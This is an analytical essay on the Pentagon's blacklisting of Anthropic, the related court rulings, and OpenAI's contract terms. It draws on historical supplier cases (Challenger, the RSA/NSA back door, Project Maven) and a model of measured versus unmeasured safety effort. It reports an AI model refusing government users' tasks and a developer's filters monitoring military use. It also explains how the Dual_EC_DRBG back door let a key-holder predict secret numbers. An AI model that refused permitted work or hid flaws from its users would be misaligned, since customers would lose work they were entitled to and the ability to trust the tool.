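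Anthropic had good evidence that the designation was a response to its public statements. In the memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being penalized, and that this changed only when it refused the contract term. Lin was not persuaded, because the company had held the same position on the two bans for two years while the Pentagon praised it, and nobody had raised a supply-chain risk until the negotiations became public.

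Lin also relied on a statement by the government's own lawyers, who wrote that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model to fit the company's moral views, whatever the contract allowed. If so, she reasoned, signing the contract would not have prevented the designation, and the refusal to sign could not have been the real reason for it.

The designation before Judge Lin rested on a 2010 law about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. She ruled that Anthropic did not fit that description. Nobody disputed that the company cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, or that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond first. Anthropic lost on its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers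 and on its claims against a few agencies that had taken little or no action.

#### The D.C. Circuit's ruling in September

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority read the 2018 law in that case more broadly. The law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the company might have noble intentions, but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

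In the majority's view, Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude. The majority found it irrelevant that the company has no remote switch, because Anthropic shapes every new version and the military cannot keep using old ones forever. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the court also noted several occasions when Claude refused tasks from government users. The only such incident the government stressed before Lin involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

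According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas called the idea of overly constrained models shutting down during an operation "deeply sobering". He thought it reasonable for Hegseth to make a clean break instead of reviewing every contractor's use of Claude. He also rejected the free speech claim, reasoning that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a term Hegseth considered essential.

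Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She noted that "manipulate" appears in the law alongside words such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate deception. In her view, a supplier that openly enforces restrictions on its product is not doing that. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government".

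#### What provoked the punishment

The two rulings are legally compatible, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, but they disagree about what provoked the government. If Lin is right, it was Anthropic's public argument, and a developer that refused quietly might have lost only the contract. If the majority is right, the refusal alone was enough to provoke the government. Keeping a safeguard would then be far riskier, because a developer could lose its place in every contractor's military work by declining to sign a single clause.

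The facts support Lin on this point. Michael was still negotiating with a company that Hegseth had just declared a danger, which makes little sense if the danger was real. In April Anthropic briefed officials on its new model, Mythos, and according to press reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had started using it. The D.C. Circuit did not have to decide whether Hegseth truly feared sabotage, because it read the law as requiring only that a covered risk exist.

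That reading could apply to any developer, because all of them shape their models by training. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models, whose inner workings nobody fully understands. The majority's ruling therefore lets the Pentagon choose, in practice, which developers to treat as a risk. But the majority tied its finding to an unresolved contract dispute, so a company that accepts the Pentagon's terms has little to fear. This gives developers who are deciding whether to keep a restriction a reason to drop it.

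#### The case now

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

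For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling against the wider boycott remains in effect, so those contractors can use Claude for anything else.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February, within hours of the ban on Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, lists three uses the company would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. Anthropic had refused two of these uses. OpenAI said that it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer and had told the government not to designate Anthropic.

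OpenAI's contract allows the Pentagon to use its models "for all lawful purposes", a phrase Anthropic would not accept. The companies differed in how they tried to limit use.

Anthropic relied on an outright ban, which applies even where the law would allow the use. OpenAI relied mainly on references to existing law. Its clause bars its models from directing autonomous weapons on their own only where a law, a regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon sets that policy itself.

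OpenAI maintains that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports that reading. A sentence on testing autonomous systems cites a Pentagon directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the words about human control are undated, so a government lawyer could argue that they refer to whatever policy is in force at the time.

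The first version was even weaker on surveillance. It prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and cited existing laws, but did not mention data the government buys, which was Amodei's main example. Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon fixed this with new language, which OpenAI published on 2 March. It prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

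These additions gave OpenAI much of what Anthropic had wanted on surveillance. But they use the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", so they do not clearly cover data that a model gathers by accident. Amodei had warned Michael that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

OpenAI also kept technical safeguards that Anthropic did not have. The military can reach its models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own filters and can update them. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances monitor the work. OpenAI argues that this makes its limits easier to enforce than Anthropic's. The evidence in Lin's order gives this argument some support, because OpenAI has some chance of noticing a breach, while Anthropic could only trust the Pentagon to keep its word.

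The value of that chance depends on details OpenAI has not published, including what its filters look for. The company also says a cloud service cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because those would need a model running on the weapon itself. That may be true of a drone that loses its radio link. But a model in a data center could still choose targets and send them to a weapon that steers itself, so OpenAI needs its filters and its contract to exclude such uses.

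| | Anthropic's terms before the break | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | Banned on a mass scale, even where lawful | Deliberate surveillance prohibited, including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | Banned | Prohibited where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Technical enforcement | None that Anthropic controlled | Cloud access only, with OpenAI's filters and cleared staff |
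| Refused tasks | Some refusals trained into the model | Same, plus filters that OpenAI can update |

The comparison is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's explanation of why Anthropic was dangerous. Michael feared a supplier that could change how its model behaves in the middle of a war. Anthropic could not do that to an installed model. OpenAI runs its filters itself and can change them, so it is much closer to having that power, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract on the day it banned Anthropic. The Pentagon was evidently willing to tolerate a supplier's technical control, but not a written rule against something the law allows.

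It also means that OpenAI's safeguards offer no protection against the treatment Anthropic received. If OpenAI's filters blocked a task that the Pentagon considered lawful, the majority's reasoning in September would apply at least as well to OpenAI. The company says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but it has known since February that such a dispute might lead to similar treatment.

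The public knows much less about the other replacements. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to take over Claude's classified work. The Pentagon's announcement of its May agreements with Google and SpaceX does not reveal whether either company got OpenAI's clause on purchased data or kept control of its own filters.

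### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. The removal took slightly longer. On 10 September Michael told reporters that it was about 90 percent complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analysts use to search intelligence data, had switched away from Anthropic months before. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by 5 October.

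Michael said that the Pentagon was wrong to rely on one model and would have been wrong even without the dispute. The best model changes from month to month, so a military tied to one developer may end up with an inferior tool. Buying from more than one developer is ordinary good sense, and a more cautious Pentagon might have done so in 2025.

Michael also described the change as an improvement. He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He had a strong incentive to say so. One official told Vincent anonymously that with a private subscription to Claude he could finish in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed those systems, which did not let him build agents or connect the AI to his email, so his comparison is not evidence against the new models.

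Each supplier now has less bargaining power. Anthropic refused when the Pentagon needed it most, with no other frontier model established on the Pentagon's classified networks, and still did not keep its two bans in a Pentagon contract. The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude, during which it had to connect and test several new models. Dropping another supplier would take less work because the alternatives are already running, so the Pentagon could soon do without a developer that insisted on a restriction today.

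Suppliers would have more power if several refused together. OpenAI's request that the Pentagon offer all developers the same terms could have been a step toward joint refusal, but OpenAI made it while signing a contract that Anthropic had just lost. Companies that coordinate more openly on what they will sell risk breaking antitrust law.

A developer with an outstanding model has some leverage even over a customer with many suppliers. The clearest example is the government's interest in Mythos only weeks after the president had ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. But only the developer with the most capable model has this leverage, and it lasts only until a rival catches up. A company that wanted to protect its restrictions this way would have a reason to build more powerful systems faster.

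### Employees and customers push back

The developers' staff opposed the government's terms more openly than their executives did. Before the February deadline, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing. On 13 March, employees of the same two companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, in a personal capacity. In Lin's court, 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the government's measures would discourage experts from debating the "catastrophic misuse" of AI. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over the Pentagon agreement.

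Besides the companies, Anthropic's supporters in the D.C. Circuit included former service secretaries, retired officers, 149 former judges, technology trade associations and a group of Catholic theologians. Clearinghouse lists one brief supporting the government, from Thayer.

On 28 February, the day after OpenAI reached its agreement, ChatGPT uninstalls in the United States rose 295 percent from the day before, and downloads of Claude rose 51 percent, according to the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower. These one-day changes do not show how many people left ChatGPT for good. If few people normally uninstall the app, even a 295 percent increase may be small compared with its hundreds of millions of users.

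The protests may have influenced the contract. OpenAI published the stronger surveillance language on the third day after the first announcement, when criticism was at its height and Amodei's example of purchased data was widely known. OpenAI said it added the language to make its principles "as clear as possible". Either way, the Pentagon accepted a limit on surveillance in March that it had not accepted from Anthropic in February, which suggests there was more room to negotiate than the ultimatum implied.

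Opposition from employees and consumers did not stop the deals themselves. OpenAI kept its agreement, and Google signed in May despite its staff's objections. In 2018, a revolt by Google employees had been enough to make the company pledge not to work on weapons. By 2026, Google had withdrawn that pledge, and its managers could point to competitors ready to take any contract it turned down.

### How far the case can be generalized

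Anthropic was unusually able to withstand the consequences of refusing because its commercial revenue was growing fast and it was protected from outside shareholders. Its survival is therefore weak evidence of how a smaller developer, or one whose investors could replace its managers, would fare. Such a company might give in at the first threat, and outsiders would never learn of the disagreement.

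The same problem affects any comparison with the companies that signed. OpenAI may have accepted the Pentagon's wording because it considered its technical safeguards better, because it wanted the business, or because it had watched Hegseth threaten Anthropic for three days. OpenAI said it hoped to calm relations between the Pentagon and the developers. Google signed only after the designation. Nobody can observe what these companies would have done if the only penalty for refusing had been losing a contract.

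Politics is even harder to separate from the dispute over safeguards. Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's ideology as well as its contract terms, and in a leaked memo, Amodei blamed the company's treatment partly on its failure to support the president. Another administration might have let the agreement lapse and bought from OpenAI. In that case, the two bans would have cost Anthropic up to $100 million a year, and there would have been no lawsuits. A future refusal could cost close to that amount or close to the much larger sums that Anthropic's executives feared, depending on who is in office.

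The money did matter in one respect, because selling Claude to the military had put the model inside classified systems and given the Pentagon a practical reason to care about its restrictions. A developer that had never sold to the Pentagon would have had no contract to dispute. But once the dispute began, nearly all the pressure came from state powers: a presidential order, two designations, and a threat to take the product by force. The Pentagon did not offer to pay more for unrestricted use, and a larger payment probably would not have changed Amodei's answer.

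The dispute also tested only one kind of safety, since both bans were rules about what customers may do with a model. Anthropic's willingness to lose business over them does not guarantee that it would be equally firm about testing a model before release or slowing its development, and it loosened its own safety policy in the same month. The terms its rivals signed also do not show whether their models are less reliable or worse aligned.

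If the September ruling stands, lawyers for the next developer that wants to refuse a Pentagon term openly will have to advise it that the government can use the 2018 law against it for doing so. The full D.C. Circuit could remove that risk by rehearing the case and adopting Henderson's reading.

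## Earlier suppliers under pressure from a government customer

Anthropic kept its safeguard and lost its government customer. Two earlier suppliers, the rocket builder Morton Thiokol and the encryption company RSA Security, did what a government customer wanted, and other people suffered as a result. A third, Google, gave up a Pentagon contract in 2018 after its staff protested. Outsiders eventually learned how much each customer was worth to its supplier and, to varying degrees, who inside the company made the decision, so these cases are useful for studying when suppliers yield to pressure.

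### Morton Thiokol and the Challenger launch

Morton Thiokol built the solid rocket motors that lifted NASA's space shuttle. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each motor's segments against hot gas. On 27 January 1986, the company's engineers in Utah learned that the forecast for the Florida launch site was well below freezing overnight and about 26°F for the launch of the shuttle Challenger the next morning. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F, and on that flight hot gas had blown past the first of the two rings in a joint. The engineers feared that colder, stiffer rubber would seal too slowly.

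That evening they held a conference call with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, rejected his reasoning, and Marshall's George Hardy said he was "appalled". Thiokol's booster manager, Joe Kilminster, backed the engineers at first, then asked for five minutes to talk in private.

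The private discussion lasted half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued hard against launching, and Boisjoly recalled that no engineer spoke in favor. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, then agreed to recommend the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

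The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging and against its engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer".

NASA is a civilian agency, so its payments to Thiokol were government revenue, not defense revenue. Analysts put them at $300 million to $400 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Thiokol in Contract Talks at Time of Blast*, or between 17 and 22 percent of the company's $1.8 billion in total sales. The Los Angeles Times' *Morton Thiokol Faces Stiff Competition* reported that aerospace made up nearly half of those sales, so NASA provided at least a third of the aerospace business. Estimates of the shuttle's share of company profits range from 15 to 20 percent. All four managers who made the decision worked on the rocket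 side, and none ran the table salt and chemical businesses that would have softened the loss of a NASA contract.

Thiokol had been the only supplier of the motors since 1973 and, at the time of the launch, was negotiating to sell NASA another 120 to 180. On 21 January, a week before the launch, NASA announced that it planned to bring in a second supplier, according to GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors. A NASA official told the Los Angeles Times that Thiokol was unhappy about the plan and that the prospect of competition had already helped lower the company's price.

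This timing makes commercial pressure plausible, but the threat was weaker than it sounds. NASA had promised Thiokol at least half of its next purchase and would not pay for a rival's factory or tests. Thomas Russell, a Thiokol spokesman, said that a competitor would need at least five years to start taking business away, and argued that Thiokol would have the contract as long as the shuttle flew. His prediction held up after the accident, when Thiokol redesigned the motors and resumed production. A later GAO review still described it as the sole supplier.

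Thiokol could also have stopped the launch. Hardy had said during the conference that he would not recommend launching over the contractor's objections, so the managers only had to repeat their first answer. NASA had no other supplier, which strengthened Thiokol's bargaining position, but the managers did not use it.

Lund's explanation had little to do with money. In ordinary reviews, Thiokol had to convince NASA that its motors were ready to fly. He told the commission that, that evening, he and his colleagues slipped into trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they could not. Boisjoly described the same reversal. If a customer can shift the burden of proof like this, a supplier may drop a warning without anyone mentioning the contract. Mason said that the remarks from Marshall had made little difference to him. The commission inferred that the managers were accommodating a customer,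 but they did not admit this, and their testimony about the private discussion concerned O-rings and test data.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed the idea that managers had knowingly traded safety for business. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that she went to the archives expecting to find misconduct and instead found an organization following its own procedures. Shuttles had come back with damaged O-rings, the engineers' repairs seemed to work, and the damage gradually came to look like an acceptable risk. She called this the "normalization of deviance". The commission's findings fit her account. Marshall formally restricted launches in July 1985 because of the joint, and Mulloy then waived the restriction for six flights in a row.

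Vaughan's theory explains well why NASA and Thiokol had kept flying with a known flaw, but it explains less well why Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation in half an hour. The managers could cite company tests in which an O-ring still sealed with large pieces cut out of it. But those tests were not new, and the engineers who knew the joint best remained unconvinced. The main change since Lund's first recommendation was that the customer had made its displeasure clear.

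GAO warned of the opposite problem, that a supplier with no competitors may have too little incentive to find and correct safety problems because its customer cannot credibly threaten to leave. The auditors cited documents that pointed to serious quality-control problems at Thiokol's plant, and said the government had too few people there to oversee the work. Both problems can occur in the same company, since a monopoly can make it careless in its daily work while a large customer makes its managers eager to please in a crisis. By signing up eight companies for classified AI, the Pentagon has reduced the danger of carelessness but increased the danger that managers will be eager to please.

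The public learned about the telephone conference only because the shuttle exploded. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's most senior representative at the launch site, had opposed the launch and told the commission about the conference, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Four senior NASA officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The Christian Science Monitor's *Questions raised about rocketmaker* reported that two Thiokol engineers who testified candidly were moved to less challenging work and later reinstated.

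No frontier developer except SpaceX is known to rely on government as heavily as Morton Thiokol did. NASA and the engineers both wanted the shuttle to return safely, but they disagreed about whether it was ready. The case is therefore a better guide to a dispute over whether a model has been tested enough than to one like Anthropic's, in which the Pentagon objected to the purpose of the safeguard. A model's failure may also never be noticed, unlike a booster's, if the model leaves the crucial item out of an intelligence summary.

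### RSA and the NSA's random numbers

In the RSA case, the customer appears to have wanted the product to be weak. Encryption scrambles a message with a secret key, which is safe only if nobody can guess it, so encryption software needs a source of unpredictable numbers. In the early 2000s, the National Security Agency promoted a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) reconstructs its history.

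The generator used two published points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. At each step it held a secret number *s*. It took its output from the point *s*Q, which is Q added to itself *s* times, and calculated its next secret number from the point *s*P. Someone who sees the output should not be able to calculate *s*P from *s*Q. But whoever picked the two points could have chosen them so that P = *d*Q, and kept *d*. That person could then multiply *s*Q by *d* to get *s*P, because *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P. This reveals the next secret number and every "random" number that follows, including the keys.

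The NSA brought this design to standards bodies in an order that limited scrutiny. It first submitted the design to an American institute whose fees keep most universities out and to an international organization that admits only national standards bodies. It then took the design to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where academic cryptographers normally examine proposals. Researchers still warned that the generator might contain a back door. The NSA replied that users could choose their own points, and said it needed NIST's approval for equipment that already used the generator. NIST looked for evidence that someone had corrupted the design and found none, but did not ask whether someone could have corrupted it. It approved the generator in 2006 as one of four options.

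RSA sold BSafe, a toolkit that other software companies used to build encryption into their products. Citing two people familiar with the deal, Menn (2013) reported for Reuters in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* that the NSA paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the toolkit's default random number generator. A longer version of the story, iTnews' *RSA paid $10m by NSA for encryption backdoor*, puts RSA's 2005 revenue at $310 million, including $27.5 million from BSafe and other developer tools. The payment therefore equaled about 3 percent of RSA's revenue that year but about 36 percent of its revenue from developer tools.

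RSA had once been among the NSA's fiercest opponents. In the 1990s it led a public campaign against the Clipper chip, which would have let officials listen to encrypted calls. By the time of the deal, its longtime chief executive, Jim Bidzos, had left, along with many of its top engineers. Former employees said that nobody raised concerns because business managers handled the contract, and the researchers who had worked closely on BSafe were mostly gone.

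RSA (2013) "categorically" denied entering a secret contract to put a generator it knew to be flawed into its products, and said it had never signed a contract with the intention of weakening them. RSA said it made the generator the default in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in improving encryption. It also said that customers were always free to choose another generator, and that it relied on NIST to judge the concerns that arose in 2007. RSA neither confirmed nor denied the $10 million in its statement.

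Much of this denial may be true. Several former employees told Reuters that officials had misled the company by presenting the formula as an advance in security. A commentary from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy accepted that RSA probably did not know of the flaw when it signed, but found its conduct after 2007 harder to excuse. By then researchers had shown publicly how the back door could work. NIST's approval was a reason to keep the generator available for customers who needed it, but NIST had never recommended making it the default. The commentary concluded that RSA had apparently given up the right to use its own expert judgment.

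RSA sold that judgment as a safeguard, and its customers could not easily notice that it was missing because the generator produced numbers that worked. Leaks from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden finally led RSA to tell customers to stop using the generator in September 2013, nine years after the date RSA gives for its decision. NIST advised against the generator that same month and removed it from its recommendations the following April.

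Juniper Networks also used the generator, and in its case defense revenue was directly involved. Its NetScreen firewall protected banks and telephone companies, and the Pentagon was a major customer. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) cites three Juniper employees and a former senior intelligence official, who said the Pentagon made some future contracts conditional on Juniper's adding Dual_EC_DRBG. The company's engineers knew about the suspected back door, and some were worried. Juniper added the generator in 2008 anyway to satisfy a large customer, and NIST's approval reassured it.

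In 2012 hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Juniper and replaced the point Q in its software with one of their own, according to Bloomberg. In effect, they took over a back door that was already there. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) explains that the change allowed an eavesdropper to decrypt traffic passing through the firewalls. Juniper did not disclose the tampering until December 2015. The feature that used Q had been added to please the Pentagon, but US military agencies were among the customers the tampering may have exposed.

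Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and Juniper and the Pentagon declined to discuss the details. If the account is right, it resembles the AI disputes more closely than the RSA payment does, because the customer used access to future contracts as leverage and the supplier's own engineers understood the risk.

The analogy is limited because the two agencies' motives differ. The flaw in RSA's and Juniper's products let the NSA read messages, while the Pentagon gains nothing from a model that deceives its users. When the Pentagon wants a model to refuse less often, it has a lawful purpose that it can state openly. Still, both RSA and Juniper treated official approval as a reason to stop asking questions, and a developer could do the same with a government evaluation of its model.

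Much of the harm also fell on people who had no part in the deals. BSafe's default went to every company that bought the toolkit. An AI developer can limit this danger by giving the military a separate version of its model, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. Other customers are still exposed if the developer carries a change made for the military, such as fewer refusals, into the version it sells them.

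### Google and Project Maven

Google's first AI work for the Pentagon was on Project Maven, which used AI to help drone operators recognize objects in video footage. Google supplied technology through a contractor, ECS Federal, an arrangement that The Intercept (2018) described as an attempt to conceal Google's role. The press revealed the contract in March 2018.

Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees that Maven was worth "only" $9 million. Internal emails obtained by The Intercept (2018) showed that her sales staff expected the revenue to grow from $15 million to $250 million a year. They also saw Maven as a way into much larger contracts, according to SiliconANGLE (2018). An extra $250 million would have been only about 0.2 percent of the 2017 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which was $111 billion. But it could have added about 6 percent to the revenue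 of the cloud business, which Google said in early 2018 was taking in over $1 billion a quarter.

More than 4,600 employees signed a petition asking Google to cancel the contract, and at least 13 resigned, Firstpost reported. On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would complete the contract, which ran until March 2019 according to BNN Bloomberg (2018), but would not seek another. She conceded that the backlash had driven the decision, The Washington Times (2018) reported. A week later Google published the principles containing its pledge not to work on weapons. In October it withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit those principles.

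The petition was addressed to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which probably affected the outcome. The cloud business stood to gain the revenue, but the engineers threatening to leave worked all over the company. Because Pichai was responsible for all of Google, he had reason to give the protest more weight than a sales team with a target to meet.

Project Maven continued after Google left. A month after the news broke, the Pentagon allocated another $100 million to the project. Palantir later took over as the main supplier, and its Maven Smart System ran Claude until 2026. Protests by Google employees kept the company out of the project for several years but did not prevent the use of AI in drone warfare.

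Google's experience in 2018 is a poor guide to the consequences an AI developer would face for refusing now. The Pentagon did not threaten to punish Google, which let a contract run out instead of rejecting a term that the Pentagon considered essential. Google's employees also had more influence then, whereas Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged their leverage over this year's agreement to be limited. Google depended so little on defense revenue that it could afford to refuse in both years, but employee opposition was widespread enough to give it a reason to refuse only in 2018.

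### How research awards can create dependence

The form of a contract can also affect how much a supplier comes to rely on a customer. Sabrina Howell, Jason Rathje, John Van Reenen and Jun Wong tested this in *Opening up Military Innovation*, a study of research awards the US Air Force makes to small companies. The Air Force specified the technology it wanted in its conventional competitions, but in the open competitions it introduced in 2018, companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force could use.

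Evaluators scored each proposal, and companies above a cutoff won. Howell and her colleagues compared companies that scored just above the cutoff with those just below it. These companies should be about equally good, so if the winners do better afterwards, the award is the likely reason. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, is much more convincing than comparing all winners with all losers, since the winners may have been stronger companies to begin with.

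Winning an open award made a company more likely to raise venture capital, obtain patents and win military contracts outside the research program. Winning a conventional award, which was more narrowly specified, had no detectable effect on any of these. It did make the company more likely to win further research awards of the same kind, so conventional awards tended to keep companies dependent on military research money.

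A company with other investors and customers should find it easier to refuse an unwelcome request. The study did not test this, because it measured investment, patents and contracts, not safety. The companies it covered were also small, and an award that transforms a start-up's prospects would make little difference to OpenAI. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with the frontier developers resemble the open awards in one respect, since the Pentagon described problems and let the companies propose solutions. The findings are more relevant to the start-ups that may replace those developers. If the Pentagon funds them to build narrow military products, they could become as dependent on it as Thiokol's rocket division was on NASA.

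### Who makes the decision

The table compares each customer's share of the whole company with its share of the business that dealt with it.

| Supplier and customer | Share of the whole company | Share of the business concerned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol and NASA | 17–22% of sales | At least a third of aerospace sales | Managers withdrew a safety warning |
| RSA and the NSA | About 3% of yearly revenue | About 36% of developer tools revenue | RSA made a flawed generator the default |
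| Google and the Pentagon | About 0.2%, if Maven had grown as hoped | About 6% of cloud revenue, on the same assumption | Google let the contract end |

In both cases where the supplier gave way, the customer provided at least a third of the revenue of the business concerned. That pattern is suggestive, but three cases cannot establish a threshold, and these three are not a fair sample. People remember Thiokol and RSA because an investigation or a leak exposed what went wrong. Suppliers that quietly resisted left little to report, and others may have given way without anyone finding out.

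Anthropic's refusal came from Amodei, who answers for the whole company, not from a manager whose department sells only to government. Many choices that affect safety don't reach the chief executive the way an ultimatum does. Someone lower down may decide how often a military version of a model should refuse requests, whether a worrying test result is serious enough to delay a delivery, or which problems to mention in a briefing to the customer.

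Decisions of that size are also the hardest for outsiders to check. Senior NASA officials did not know that Thiokol's engineers had objected, and software companies that bought BSafe did not know why RSA had chosen its default. An AI developer's commercial customers would be in a similar position if its government team agreed to relax a filter. A developer could reduce the risk by letting its safety staff take objections directly to executives without sales targets. Thiokol's engineers had no such route the night before the launch, because the most senior manager in the room ran the division that sold the rockets.

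## Whether the military's demand for reliability makes models safer

An AI model that drops a warning from a military intelligence summary or misidentifies a building may get soldiers or civilians killed, and the officer who trusted it will have to explain why. The military therefore has more reason than most buyers to insist on testing and to pay for predictable systems. A developer that wants military contracts has to find out how its models fail, fix what it can, and show that the fixes work. Much of this work improves the underlying model, which the developer also uses in its commercial products, so a bank or a hospital gets a more dependable model without paying for the research.

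Officials have promised that the government will demand reliable AI. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* quotes his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as saying that the country's defenders deserve "the best, most secure and most reliable AI in the world". In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House promises that the systems in use will be "robust, steerable, controllable". "Steerable" and "controllable" suggest an interest in alignment as well as reliability.

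The military's demand for reliability could make models safer even if its contracts are small. Bowne's interviewees said that commercial buyers treat the Pentagon's approval as a sign that a product is secure. A demanding military test could therefore raise standards for commercial customers too, but only if the Pentagon rewards the right qualities and the developer supplies them without neglecting safety work that the Pentagon does not check.

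### Rewarding what the buyer can measure

A standard economic analysis of that risk of neglect is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which examines what happens when an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. For example, paying teachers according to their students' test scores might make them work harder, but they might also spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

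In another example, homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing a renovation on time, even though delays are common and disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that such a bonus would encourage the builder to cut corners, because a homeowner can check the date but cannot easily measure care and attention to detail. These bonuses are common in commercial construction, where the work is more standardized and buyers can monitor its quality.

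A small version of their model shows how this could apply to AI. A developer chooses how much effort *m* to put into qualities the buyer measures and how much effort *u* to put into safety the buyer does not measure. Each unit of *m* earns the developer β. Each unit of *u* earns it γ, which stands for every other reason to care about safety, such as its executives' convictions, its other customers, and fear of a scandal. The developer tries to maximize

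β*m* + γ*u* − (*m*² + *u*² + 2*kmu*)/2.

The part after the minus sign is the cost of the work. Because of the squares, each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before. The number *k*, which lies between −1 and 1, sets how work of one kind affects the cost of the other. A positive *k* means that work on one makes the other more expensive, perhaps because both need the same engineers, while a negative *k* means that it makes the other cheaper, perhaps because both use the same testing tools.

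The developer adds each kind of effort until one more unit would cost as much as it earns. This gives two equations, β = *m* + *ku* and γ = *u* + *km*, and solving them for unmeasured safety gives

*u* = (γ − *k*β)/(1 − *k*²).

The table sets γ at 1 and shows what happens when the buyer raises its reward from 1 to 1.5.

| Link between the two kinds of work | Reward β | Measured effort *m* | Unmeasured safety *u* |
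|---|---|---|---|
| They compete (*k* = 0.5) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| They are independent (*k* = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| They help each other (*k* = −0.5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| | 1.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

When the two kinds of work compete, the higher reward cuts unmeasured safety in half, and a reward of 2 would eliminate it. When they complement each other, the same increase raises unmeasured safety from 2 to 2.33. The dispute about defense revenue is therefore largely about what the Pentagon measures and whether *k* is positive or negative, which people can disagree about even if they agree that the military wants reliable systems.

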